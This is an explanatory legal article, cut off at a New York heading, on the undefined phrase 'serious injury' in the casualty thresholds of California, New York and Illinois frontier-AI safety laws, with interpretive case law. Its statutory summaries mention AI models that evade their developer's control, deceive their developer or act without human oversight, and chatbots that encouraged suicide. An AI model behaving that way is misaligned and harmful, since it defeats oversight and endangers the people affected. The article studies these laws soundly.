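# What "serious injury" means in the casualty thresholds of AI safety statutes

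## The AI statutes and their casualty counts

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" AI models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The laws require the companies that train these models to plan for catastrophes, publish their plans and report certain accidents to the state. All three set the threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but none defines "serious injury".

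Disasters tend to leave many people with injuries that are neither clearly serious, like a lost leg, nor clearly minor, like a grazed knee. These people might have a broken wrist, a week of vomiting, a night in hospital for observation, or a permanent fear of trains. If an attack kills 15 people and leaves 200 with injuries like these, the legal total could be anywhere from 15 to 215, a range that includes the threshold of 50.

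### The clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of these statutes. It became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect the following January. In section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will play a material part in one of two kinds of harm. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is property damage or loss above $1 billion. In either case, the harm must arise from "a single incident".

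Deaths and serious injuries most naturally count toward one total, so one death and 50 serious injuries would be enough to meet the threshold of "more than 50." Because the clause concerns a risk, a company usually has to apply it to people who haven't been hurt yet, without medical records of their injuries. Property damage is a separate way to meet the threshold, so the injury count matters most in disasters that spare property, as the release of a germ or nerve agent can. A bomb in a city center might cause more than $1 billion in damage regardless of how many people it injured.

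New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same clause, with "fifty" spelled out, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420. Definitions* (2026). That part of the General Business Law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text the state senate passed, also has the clause. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a 52–5 vote in the Senate, a 110–0 vote in the House and no House amendments. The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

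The lists of definitions in the California, New York and Illinois statutes do not include any kind of injury. California's list has twelve terms, New York's sixteen and Illinois's fifteen. They cover "affiliate", "deploy", "model weight" (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) and "property", and two of the states also define "person".

All three laws define a "frontier developer" as someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When SB 53 passed, the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, counted five companies covered by the law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

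### What the model has to do

An incident with fifty-one casualties counts as a catastrophe only if it also involves a frontier model doing one of three things. These largely determine which kinds of injuries anyone would have to count.

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
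- It evades the control of its developer or its user.

Weapons of the first kind mostly make people ill. Victims may feel fine for days after inhaling something, or may never learn whether the dose was large enough to matter. A cyberattack hurts people indirectly, for instance by cutting the power to a hospital or disrupting the controls of a chemical plant. Murder and assault cause ordinary wounds, while extortion and theft mostly cause financial loss and distress. Escape from control implies no particular injury. The word "injury" is therefore an awkward fit for the cases lawmakers had most in mind, especially the weapons.

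A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's combination with other software where the model itself made no material contribution.

Senator Wiener was not sure exactly what the bill covered. At a hearing on September 11, 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked for the worst scenario the bill was meant to address. Wiener named weapons and attacks on the banking system and the electric grid, then brought up chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, which he said "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". Such deaths almost certainly don't meet the casualty threshold, because they happen one at a time and the clause requires more than 50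 casualties from a single incident. The laws also mention injury outside the threshold.

### Three phrases for injury

Each of the three laws uses three different phrases for physical harm and defines none of them.

| Phrase | Where it stands | People needed | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious injury" | Definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50, deaths included | Safety frameworks, risk assessments, public statements, whistleblower protection, some incident reports |
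| "Bodily injury" | Definition of critical safety incident | One | Incident reports within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| "Serious physical injury" | Rule on urgent reports | One, at imminent risk | Disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours |

The first phrase matters most. In California, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside testers and how it handles models that only its own staff can use. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from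 internal use. New York has its own framework requirement, and Illinois copies California's, starting in 2028, and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm.

All of this depends on the casualty threshold. If one company takes "serious injury" to mean permanent disability and another takes it to mean any hospital stay, the first will find fewer scenarios that reach 51 casualties, so it will have less to assess and publish. Both could say in good conscience that they had complied.

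The rule on truthful statements does little to close that gap. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", but California and Illinois exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A narrow reading of an undefined phrase will often meet both conditions. Only large developers face fines in either state, and the fines aren't large for companies of that size: up to $1 million per violation in California, and in Illinois up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

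The term "bodily injury" instead helps define a "critical safety incident", an event that a developer must report. Of the four kinds of incident, two count only if they cause death or bodily injury: tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and losing control of a model. One person is enough, and the injury apparently needn't be serious. A developer would therefore have to report a loss of control that broke someone's finger, but perhaps not one that only wiped a company's records.

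The other two sorts depend on the threshold. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The other is a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the first, if an attack could easily have maimed 200 people but maimed 12, it isn't obvious whether the catastrophic risk came to pass.

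California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois has a similar rule. Reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

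The third phrase, "serious physical injury", shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Within that time, the developer must tell an authority that suits the emergency, such as the police, about any critical safety incident that creates "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The rule is weak as an early warning because the event must already be a critical safety incident. A theft of model weights doesn't qualify under the category for such thefts until somebody has died or been hurt, even if the thieves are about to use the weights in an attack. Of the four kinds of incident, only the one involving a deceptive model can trigger the 24-hour rule before any harm is done.

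Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois depends on both "serious injury" and "bodily injury". The two states forbid a developer to punish certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, a term whose definition uses "serious injury". The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the definition of those incidents uses "bodily injury". An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, which leaves some room for honest error about what the threshold means.

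California put its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, with a second set of definitions. The casualty clause is the same there, but it applies to "foundation models", a category with no minimum computing power. Wiener told the committee in September that this is why the protections reach smaller models. The Labor Code version of "critical safety incident" also includes a theft of weights that damages property but injures no one. "Serious injury" appears in two California codes, and neither defines it.

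### From 100 to 50

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, using the term "critical harm" rather than "catastrophic risk". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, noted that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

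The early New York bill had a casualty threshold of 100 and a lower bar for reporting than the present law. A safety incident was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Bill Richling, a spokesman for State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that this "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm". Before the Act came into force, the state rewrote it along the lines of California's law. The casualty threshold fell to 51, and a theft of model weights that injured no one was no longer reportable in itself.

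California started with nearly the same threshold, which was more than 100 people in the July 8, 2025, version of SB 53. (Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, used the term "mass casualties" without giving a number.) The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, prints the amended bill with the old number next to the new one, 50. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the bill was amended on July 17.

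The July analysis explains the other main amendments (the audits, the revenue test, the 24-hour rule and the penalties) at some length but gives no reason for the new threshold of 50. The closest thing to an explanation is in the San Francisco Public Press. It reports that at a committee hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told Wiener that every life is sacred and added, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot." Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later recalled that "We had to pick a number." That explains why the bill has a number, but not why the number is 50. The newspaper also dates the change to September 5, which can't be right, because the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the version dated September 2, already uses the figure of 50.

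Other, less noticed changes that summer also affected the count. In the July 8 text, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law keeps only the single incident, so a model that helps a poisoner seriously injure 60 people over a year may never reach the threshold. The July text also made any theft of model weights reportable, along with any loss of control that damaged property. By September, both had to result in death or bodily injury to be reportable. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with extreme risks from technology, objected that stolen weights "should be a huge, huge red flag" whether or not anyone has been hurt. Whether a theft must be reported to the state now depends on the phrase "death or bodily injury", which the law does not define.

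The July amendments added the 24-hour rule, which introduced the phrase "serious physical injury". The bill already contained "serious injury" and "bodily injury", and nothing in the July analysis suggests that anyone compared the three phrases.

Opponents didn't press the point either. In a letter that the September analysis reprints, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching". It objected to how likely a harm had to be and to the idea of a model escaping human control, but not to the term "serious injury". That is a little strange, because the choice between counting only the maimed and counting everyone who saw a doctor could matter far more than halving the threshold.

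### How summaries change the test

People who write about these laws have to shorten the clause, and they often change its meaning when they do. Some of these changes come from the legislature. In the July analysis, committee staff described catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage", then set out the full clause, including serious injuries, on the next page. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysis for the September hearing likewise has "more than 50 deaths" in the synopsis and the correct wording a page later. The September 2 floor analysis also has the deaths-only version. A legislator who read only the opening pages would not have learned that serious injuries count toward the threshold.

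Summaries from outside the Capitol misstate the test in several ways. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described it as serious injury to more than 50 people and left out deaths. Johnson, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a short guide for the news site CalMatters, wrote of "the death or injury of 50 or more people", which drops "serious" and lowers the minimum from 51 to 50. The Future of Privacy Forum also wrote "50 or more". It also listed the three kinds of model conduct as alternatives to the casualty count, which would make helping with a weapon a catastrophic risk even when nobody was likely to be harmed.

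In a hypothetical case, a model acting without human direction hacks a chemical plant and causes an explosion. It kills 8 people, leaves 45 with deep burns or crushed limbs, and sends 300 home with cuts and bruises. The total is 53 under the statute's wording, which meets the threshold. It is 8 under the committee's synopsis, 45 under MultiState's version taken literally, and 353 under Johnson's. If 20 people were badly hurt instead of 45, the statutory total would fall to 28, well below the threshold, while the total under Johnson's version would still be 328.

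Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to publish a document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. The law sets no fine for deaths or injuries themselves. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly treated the casualty threshold as the trigger for a fine, describing the $1 million maximum as the penalty for an event that "injures or kills 50 people", or $20,000 per life.

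## How a court would read "serious injury" without a definition

No court appears to have ruled on what "serious injury" means in any of the three AI laws. Courts have had little chance to, because only California's law is in force yet, and in California and New York only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The first ruling could well come in a fired employee's lawsuit instead. California's SB 53 lets the employees it protects sue over retaliation, and a judge might then have to decide whether one of them had reasonable cause to believe that a "catastrophic risk" posed a danger.

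Academic papers that mention the clause tend to repeat or reword it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a safety argument by Google DeepMind, gives New York's test as "death or severe injury". The reviewers were looking for a definition of "severe harm" and wrote their own, which required more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or over a billion in economic damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes California's figures as "clear trigger points", although what counts toward them is unclear. The same paper criticizes the European Union's AI Act for the phrase "serious harm to a person's health", because it gives developers no measurable threshold for seriousness. The same objection applies equally to "serious injury".

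Courts have a routine for interpreting undefined words. Alexi's *What is the test for determining the meaning of a dictionary definition*, a page from a legal research service, quotes the California version from *People v. Costella* (2017). The court tries to find out what the legislature intended, starting with the usual and ordinary meaning of the words. If they are ambiguous, it can turn to legislative history, the statute's purpose and public policy. The words come first because they are "generally the most reliable indicator" of legislative intent, according to the California Supreme Court in *People v. Trevino* (2001). New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, also starts from the text, as in *Majewski v. Broadalbin-Perth Central School District* (1998).

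### Ordinary meaning

A court may look up an ordinary word in a dictionary. The usual California authority for this is the state Supreme Court's *Wasatch etc. v. Degrate* (2005), a dispute over how much notice a landlord owed a tenant on federal rent assistance. Alexi quotes a later case that relies on *Wasatch* for this rule. In New York, the Court of Appeals used dictionaries in *Yaniveth R. v. LTD Realty Co.* (2016) when it held that a small child did not "reside" in an apartment where her grandmother looked after her for about 50 hours a week.

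Dictionaries define "serious" as grave, or as having dangerous possible consequences, and "injury" as hurt, damage or loss. These definitions give little help with cases between a grazed knee and a lost leg, because an injury can be dangerous without being lasting, or lasting without being dangerous. A man who inhales a nerve agent, stops breathing, and leaves the hospital two days later has come close to death but has no lasting damage. A woman who loses the tip of a finger was never in danger, but the loss is permanent. Most English speakers would probably call the first injury serious, and they might disagree about the second.

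California judges know that dictionaries can mislead. The law firm Severson quotes a 2019 appeal ruling, A.S. v. Miller, which urges "great caution" in using them and calls a dictionary "a museum of words". A state supreme court opinion on the California Courts website illustrates the problem. A statute gave owners five years to sue, and heightened damages, for "injuries" to their trees. Fire injures a tree in the dictionary sense, but the court considered the purpose of the whole statute and held that it covered direct, intentional injury, such as cutting down a neighbor's trees, and not damage from a fire that escaped through negligence.

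### Next to "death"

Words can take some of their meaning from the words around them, a principle lawyers call *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its companions"). In Moore v. California State Board of Accountancy (1992), the California Supreme Court explained that courts will read an item in a list narrowly if a broad reading would make it markedly unlike the others. In State v. Mobil Oil Corp. (1976), New York's Court of Appeals read "arrangement" in the state's antitrust law as requiring a mutual commitment, partly because the word appeared beside "contract" and "combination".

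The AI laws list "serious injury" alongside "death", which suggests an injury grave enough to belong in the same category. The wider context also suggests this, because the phrase helps define a "catastrophic" risk and the alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in property damage. If lawmakers saw the two thresholds as roughly equal, each of the 51 casualties would correspond to nearly $20 million of damage, which seems too much for an injury like a broken wrist.

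This argument has limited force. Two items barely make a list, and there is no sign that anyone calculated how much property damage should count as equivalent to a given number of casualties. People also often mention deaths and injuries together, as in "the crash killed two and injured nine", without implying that the nine nearly died. Reading "serious injury" alongside "death" probably rules out trivial injuries, which "serious" already does, and slightly strengthens the case against counting moderate ones.

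### "Bodily injury" and "serious injury"

When lawmakers use different words, courts presume that they meant different things. In *People v. Trevino*, the court had to decide whether an earlier murder conviction counted against a defendant whom California would have considered too young for an adult trial. One statute's test was whether the same "person" could have gone to prison in California, and a related statute used different language. The judges inferred that the legislature meant different things by the two. Norton Tooby, a California lawyer, cites *Briggs v. Eden Council for Hope & Opportunity* (1999) for the same presumption within a single statute. The New York equivalent is *Albano v. Kirby* (1975).

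SB 53's casualty threshold requires "serious injury", but a loss of control is reportable if it causes any "bodily injury". Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and causes an accident that leaves 60 people with small burns on their hands. The burns are bodily injuries, so the developer must report the loss of control. If "serious injury" meant the same as "bodily injury", the accident would also meet the threshold for a catastrophe. The presumption prevents that result because it implies that some bodily injuries are not serious.

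A "serious injury" must be worse than a minor one, because the word "serious" would otherwise add nothing. Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect. In *Kleffman v. Vonage Holdings Corp* (2010), a case about junk email, the California Supreme Court did this by giving "falsified" and "misrepresented" separate meanings. But the presumption doesn't establish how much worse than a small burn a serious injury has to be. It also produces an awkward result when a statute says "serious physical injury", because giving effect to "physical" might suggest that a "serious injury" needn't be physical at all.

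One could reply that the drafters weren't being that careful, and SB 53's two definitions of "catastrophic risk" are good evidence for this. The main definition covers certain acts that would be crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human", while the whistleblower version, in California's *Labor Code section 1107*, says "if committed by a human". One version excludes harm from a combination of programs "if" the model did not materially contribute, and the other uses "where". It would be hard to argue that these differences affect the meaning, and the legislature passed both versions in the same bill. Committee staff were casual about the injury phrases too. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new requirement of "death or bodily injury" as a limit to incidents that "actually result in harm".

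Courts recognize that statutory wording can drift over time. In *Kaanaana v. Barrett Business Services, Inc.*, a case about which workers must receive the prevailing wage, Justice Corrigan observed that lawmakers had used "various formulations" to describe public works, but those statutes had built up over nearly 90 years. Lawmakers put together the injury phrases in SB 53 within a few months, in a 16-page bill, so a judge would have less reason to excuse the inconsistency.

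The contrast between "bodily" and "serious" injury in New York's law comes from California. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the final RAISE Act adopted California's term "critical safety incident" along with its definition. A New York judge who relied on the contrast would therefore be relying on California's drafting, where the difference may not have been deliberate.

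The presumption is strong enough to show that "serious injury" is a higher bar than "bodily injury", but it is a poor basis for any more exact reading.

### Purpose, and whether to read the law narrowly

In People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court (1996), a case about lead from faucets, the California Supreme Court said that courts should generally give a broad reading to civil laws that protect the public, in favor of that protection. The law in that case, Proposition 65, carried civil penalties, as SB 53 does. A developer facing a fine of up to $1 million would argue that courts should read an unclear penalty law in the developer's favor. Courts often do so in criminal cases, under the rule of lenity, but SB 53 imposes only civil penalties.

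The California Legislature also directs in SB 53 that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A liberal reading resolves doubts in favor of what the law is trying to achieve. The instruction covers the whole act, including the definitions and the whistleblower rules.

New York's article has no obvious counterpart. None of the ten headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns how to read the law. New York courts do read some safety laws generously without being told to. In Rocovich v. Consolidated Edison (1991), the Court of Appeals repeated that judges should read the state's Scaffold Law, which protects construction workers from falls and falling objects, as liberally as its purpose requires. The worker in that case lost anyway: his foot had slipped into a shallow trough of hot oil, and the judges didn't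 consider this the sort of danger that the law was about. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the Scaffold Law lets injured workers sue, while the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue.)

A court would need some idea of SB 53's purpose to read "serious injury" generously, and the law has more than one. Its opening findings mention public trust, accountability and prompt warning of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". These aims favor counting borderline injuries as serious, because that leads to more disclosure. But the findings also mention "catastrophic risks" and avoiding burdens on smaller companies. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". That remark favors a narrow reading, although the legislature soon halved the threshold.

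Another finding, which calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective", is perhaps more useful. A test that depends on each company's own sense of how grave an injury is would be neither standardized nor objective. The finding therefore supports a reading that different developers could apply in the same way, such as one based on the kind of treatment victims would need. It doesn't show which such reading is right, and a judge can't invent one. Alexi's page also quotes Burden v. Snowden (1992), in which the California Supreme Court warned judges against adding to clear words to serve a purpose that doesn't appear in the statute or its history. Requiring that an injury be "permanent", for example, would look very much like adding a word.

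In California, the case for a broad reading is stronger than the case for a narrow one, because the legislature asked for a broad reading. New York courts would probably read the term broadly too, though this is less certain. The consequences of a broad reading are fairly mild, which should make it easier for a judge to accept. Finding that a scenario would seriously injure 51 people gives a large developer more to assess and write about, but doesn't make it liable for the injuries. A court would still have to give effect to the word "serious", so a broad reading could cover a broken leg that heals in three months but would be very unlikely to cover a bruise.

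### From "mass casualties" to "serious injury"

If the words remain ambiguous, a California court can look at how the bill developed. For SB 53, that history begins with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes a bill that regulated "critical harm". One form of critical harm was mass casualties caused by a weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a "serious or violent felony" if a person did it. The summary doesn't define mass casualties, but the analysis mentions that Wiener had promised to further refine the bill's terminology.

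The version that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), changed the language on injuries. It no longer referred to serious or violent felonies. Instead, a model acting with limited human oversight had to cause "death, great bodily injury, property damage, or property loss" through conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. "Great bodily injury" is a settled term in California criminal law, with a definition and many years of case law. The bill's section on penalties used a different phrase, "death or bodily harm", and the bill still used "mass casualties" without defining it.

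SB 53 uses neither "mass casualties" nor "great bodily injury". A developer or an attorney general could argue that this was deliberate, because Wiener wrote both bills and the earlier one used "great bodily injury", a phrase that every California prosecutor knows. Courts sometimes draw conclusions from such omissions. In Fairbanks v. Superior Court (2009), an opinion that Syfert reproduces, the California Supreme Court considered a consumer law whose definition of "services" resembled one in a model act. The model act's definition included insurance and California's did not, so the court concluded that the legislature had not meant to treat all insurance as a service. It also cited an earlier case in which a court drew an inference from the deletion of a provision from a proposed law.

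The argument is weaker for SB 53, because "great bodily injury" was never the measure of casualties in SB 1047. It appeared in a list of results that also included property damage, so a model could meet that part of the test without hurting anyone. The casualty measure was "mass casualties", which SB 53 replaced with a number of people dead or seriously injured. "Great bodily injury" then disappeared with the passage around it. In July 2025, SB 53 again referred to a "serious or violent felony", much as SB 1047 had in June 2024, which suggests that the drafters had gone back to older wording. By September they had replaced that phrase with a short list of crimes.

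Other terms changed too. SB 1047's "critical harm" became "critical risk" in an early version of SB 53, according to the California Legislature's official bill analysis, *SB 53*, and finally "catastrophic risk". The July 2025 analysis reprints parts of Newsom's veto message, but they are about which models SB 1047 covered and the evidence behind it, not about injuries, so they don't explain the change either.

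Even if the drafters rejected "great bodily injury", it isn't clear what they wanted instead. They might have thought it too strict, too lenient or too closely associated with crime. They probably meant nothing in particular by dropping it. A court could still use the penal definition as a guide to what "serious" means, but it couldn't assume that the legislature had adopted that definition or ruled it out. The question hardly arises in New York, because both versions of the RAISE Act use "serious injury".

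### Borrowing a definition

Taking a definition from another law would be the easiest way to settle the meaning, but *Kleffman v. Vonage* shows why a court might refuse. The plaintiff wanted the judges to apply a federal standard for misleading email headers to California's junk email law. According to a Chapman University case note, also titled *Kleffman v. Vonage*, the legislature had not adopted that standard when it wrote the California provision, and Kleffman lost.

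SB 53's whistleblower rules, in the Labor Code, define "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by citing the section of the Business and Professions Code that defines them. The drafters therefore knew how to borrow a definition, but they didn't borrow one for "serious injury" from criminal or workplace law.

If a court still wanted to borrow a definition, the source with the closest wording may be the least suitable. New York's insurance law has a "serious injury" test, which determines whether someone hurt in a car crash can seek damages for pain and suffering. *New York Tackles Auto Insurance Fraud and Legal System Abuse*, an article in the insurance trade publication IA Magazine, reports that the state has tightened the test as part of an effort to lower premiums. If a court applied that definition to the RAISE Act, a change meant to make car insurance cheaper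 could also reduce the number of people who count as seriously injured by a nerve agent.

Judges are more likely to treat other laws as evidence of what people usually mean by a serious injury. If several laws count a fracture, for example, that suggests the ordinary meaning includes one. The evidence is modest, though, because each law sets its threshold for its own purposes.

### Thirty dead and twenty-five injured

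Courts would also have to decide whether to count deaths and serious injuries together. An attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others would meet the threshold of more than 50 if the two are combined, but not if they are counted separately.

The wording allows deaths and serious injuries to be counted either together or separately. "The death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" could grammatically be expanded to "the death of more than 50 people, or serious injury to more than 50 people", which gives two separate tests. The neighboring words about property are clearer. They refer to more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property", and because the amount comes before both kinds of harm, $600 million in damage and $500 million in losses plainly add up to $1.1 billion. A developer could point out that the number of people comes at the end of its phrase instead,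 but that is probably just a result of English word order.

If deaths and injuries were counted separately, an attack that killed 50 people and maimed another 50 would not count as a catastrophe, while one that maimed 51 and killed nobody would. It is very unlikely that any legislature wanted this, and courts try to avoid absurd readings when the words allow a sensible one.

The separate reading is also hard to apply to the people who died, because anyone who dies of burns or poisoning was seriously injured first. Even if serious injuries alone had to exceed 50, the attack in the example would meet the threshold, with 55 serious injuries, 30 of them fatal. To reach a different result, a court would have to hold that fatal injuries don't count as serious injuries.

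The drafting history also supports adding deaths and injuries together. SB 1047 used the word "casualties", which ordinarily covers both the dead and the injured. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), referred to "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", which reads naturally as a single group. California's July 2025 committee analysis listed deaths and injuries in one bullet point and property in another. Lawyers and researchers have read the final text the same way. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) labels deaths and injuries together as (a) and property damage as (b), and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* refers to a "50-casualty" threshold.

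A court would therefore almost certainly add the dead and the injured together. It would count people rather than injuries, so a victim with burns and a broken arm counts once. If one of the 25 injured people dies a week after the attack, there are 31 dead and 24 injured, and the total is still 55.

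## Serious and great bodily injury in criminal law

American law grades injuries mostly in its criminal codes. A punch that leaves a bruise and one that cracks a skull can be different crimes with very different sentences, so legislatures have had to define when an injury becomes grave, and defendants have had good reason to argue over where that line falls. California, New York, Illinois and the federal government each have at least one term for grave injuries. None of these terms is simply "serious injury", and they differ on whether an injury as common as a broken arm qualifies.

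### California's two terms

A person who personally inflicts "great bodily injury" while committing a felony normally gets three extra years in prison. The current statute, in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 12022.7*, defines the term as "a significant or substantial physical injury" and gives no examples. The standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 3160. Great Bodily Injury*, adds only that the injury must be "greater than minor or moderate harm". The statute raises the three years to five if the victim falls into a coma from a brain injury or is permanently paralyzed, so great bodily injury must also include many less severe injuries.

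"Serious bodily injury" comes from section 243, on battery, and means "a serious impairment of physical condition". The legislature gave six examples:

- loss of consciousness
- concussion
- bone fracture
- protracted loss or impairment of function in a limb or organ
- a wound that needs extensive stitching
- serious disfigurement

Only the fourth example requires lasting harm. The list isn't exhaustive, and an injury on it doesn't automatically qualify. The Supreme Court of California described such examples as illustrations in *People v. Santana* (2013), so a jury could find a particular hairline fracture too minor to qualify.

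*People v. Escobar* (Arabian, 1992) settled a dispute over how long a great bodily injury has to last. A man had kidnapped and raped a woman, leaving her with extensive bruises and scrapes, an injured neck, and pain that affected her walking for more than a week. A jury found great bodily injury. The Court of Appeal threw out that finding because the harm wasn't "severe" and "protracted", but the state supreme court restored it.

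The reason lay in the history of section 12022.7. The legislature's first version, from 1976, listed injuries in strict terms such as "prolonged" loss of consciousness, "severe" concussion and "protracted" impairment. Before that version took effect, lawmakers replaced the list with general wording from the jury instructions of the day. A 1978 decision, *People v. Caudillo*, in effect restored the strict adjectives. Arabian held that this was a mistake and that a great bodily injury need not be permanent, prolonged or protracted. Justice Mosk agreed that the woman's injuries qualified but disagreed about the history. He thought the legislature had changed the words without lowering the threshold, because the jury instruction it copied excluded even "moderate harm".

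*Escobar* is relevant to SB 53 even if no court borrows the penal definition. A developer who argued that "serious injury" means lasting injury would be asking a California judge to add a duration requirement that the legislature didn't write. In *Escobar*, the California Supreme Court refused to add one to a similar phrase.

Sixteen years later, in *People v. Cross* (2008), the Supreme Court of California upheld a finding of great bodily injury to a 13-year-old whose stepfather had made her pregnant. The jury had acquitted him of forcible rape, and the pregnancy had no medical complications, but the court held that great bodily injury requires neither force nor complications. It said that prosecutors usually prove great bodily injury with evidence of the injury's severity, the resulting pain, or the medical care required. Its examples included second-degree burns that needed at least a month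 of treatment and a soft-tissue gunshot wound that kept the victim from walking unaided for seven weeks.

In a separate opinion in *Cross*, Justice Corrigan placed broken bones on a continuum from a small hairline fracture that needs no treatment to a compound fracture of a major bone that needs surgery. Each jury decides where on that continuum a fracture becomes great bodily injury.

### A severe injury that wasn't "great"

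Justice Liu (2023) explained in *In re Cabrera* why "serious bodily injury" and "great bodily injury" are not quite equivalent, though California courts have often called them "essentially equivalent". Miguel Cabrera had punched a man he had met at a bar that day. The man fell, hit his head on a driveway and lay unconscious for several minutes. His doctor could see his skull through the inch-long cut, which took three stitches to close.

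The jury found serious bodily injury but couldn't agree on great bodily injury. The jurors asked the judge for definitions of mild and moderate injury, and he told them that "there really are no specific definitions". Two days later they asked whether agreeing that the injury was "severe" meant they also had to find great bodily injury. The judge referred them back to their instructions. After they deadlocked, he found great bodily injury himself and added five years to the sentence.

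The state supreme court held that the trial judge had violated Cabrera's right to a jury trial. The attorney general had argued that "serious bodily injury" and "great bodily injury" require the same severity, so a finding of one established the other. But juries in two earlier cases had found a serious bodily injury and rejected a great one. In *People v. Taylor* (2004), the victim had a broken bone around one eye that would normally heal without treatment. In *People v. Thomas* (2019), two punches broke a man's jaw in two places. Surgeons put in screws and plates and wired the jaw shut, and he had permanent nerve damage.

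The *Thomas* verdict is hard to reconcile with other cases. In *Santana*, the jury found great bodily injury from three gunshot wounds to the leg and buttock that needed no stitches. The victim walked with a cane for a while and couldn't play football when he went back to school. Bruises and a heavy limp were enough in *Escobar*. Perhaps the *Thomas* jurors were compromising, or thought the sentence would be too long. Appeal courts treat the severity of an injury as a question of fact for each jury and ask only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the result, so they don't try to make such verdicts consistent.

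California courts haven't settled whether every great bodily injury is also a serious one. An earlier opinion had assumed so, and Liu left that assumption alone. But *Santana* held that a jury instruction on mayhem, the crime of maiming someone, shouldn't require "serious bodily injury" merely because earlier cases had said that mayhem involves great bodily injury. A court that wanted to apply California's criminal-law meaning to SB 53 would first have to choose between two definitions that the state supreme court has declined to merge.

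California's elder-abuse law contains a third definition of "serious bodily injury", which appears in Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 15610.67*. It covers injuries involving extreme pain, a substantial risk of death or protracted impairment, as well as any injury "requiring medical intervention", such as hospitalization, surgery or physical rehabilitation. A broken arm that a doctor has to set would seem to qualify.

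### New York and the word "protracted"

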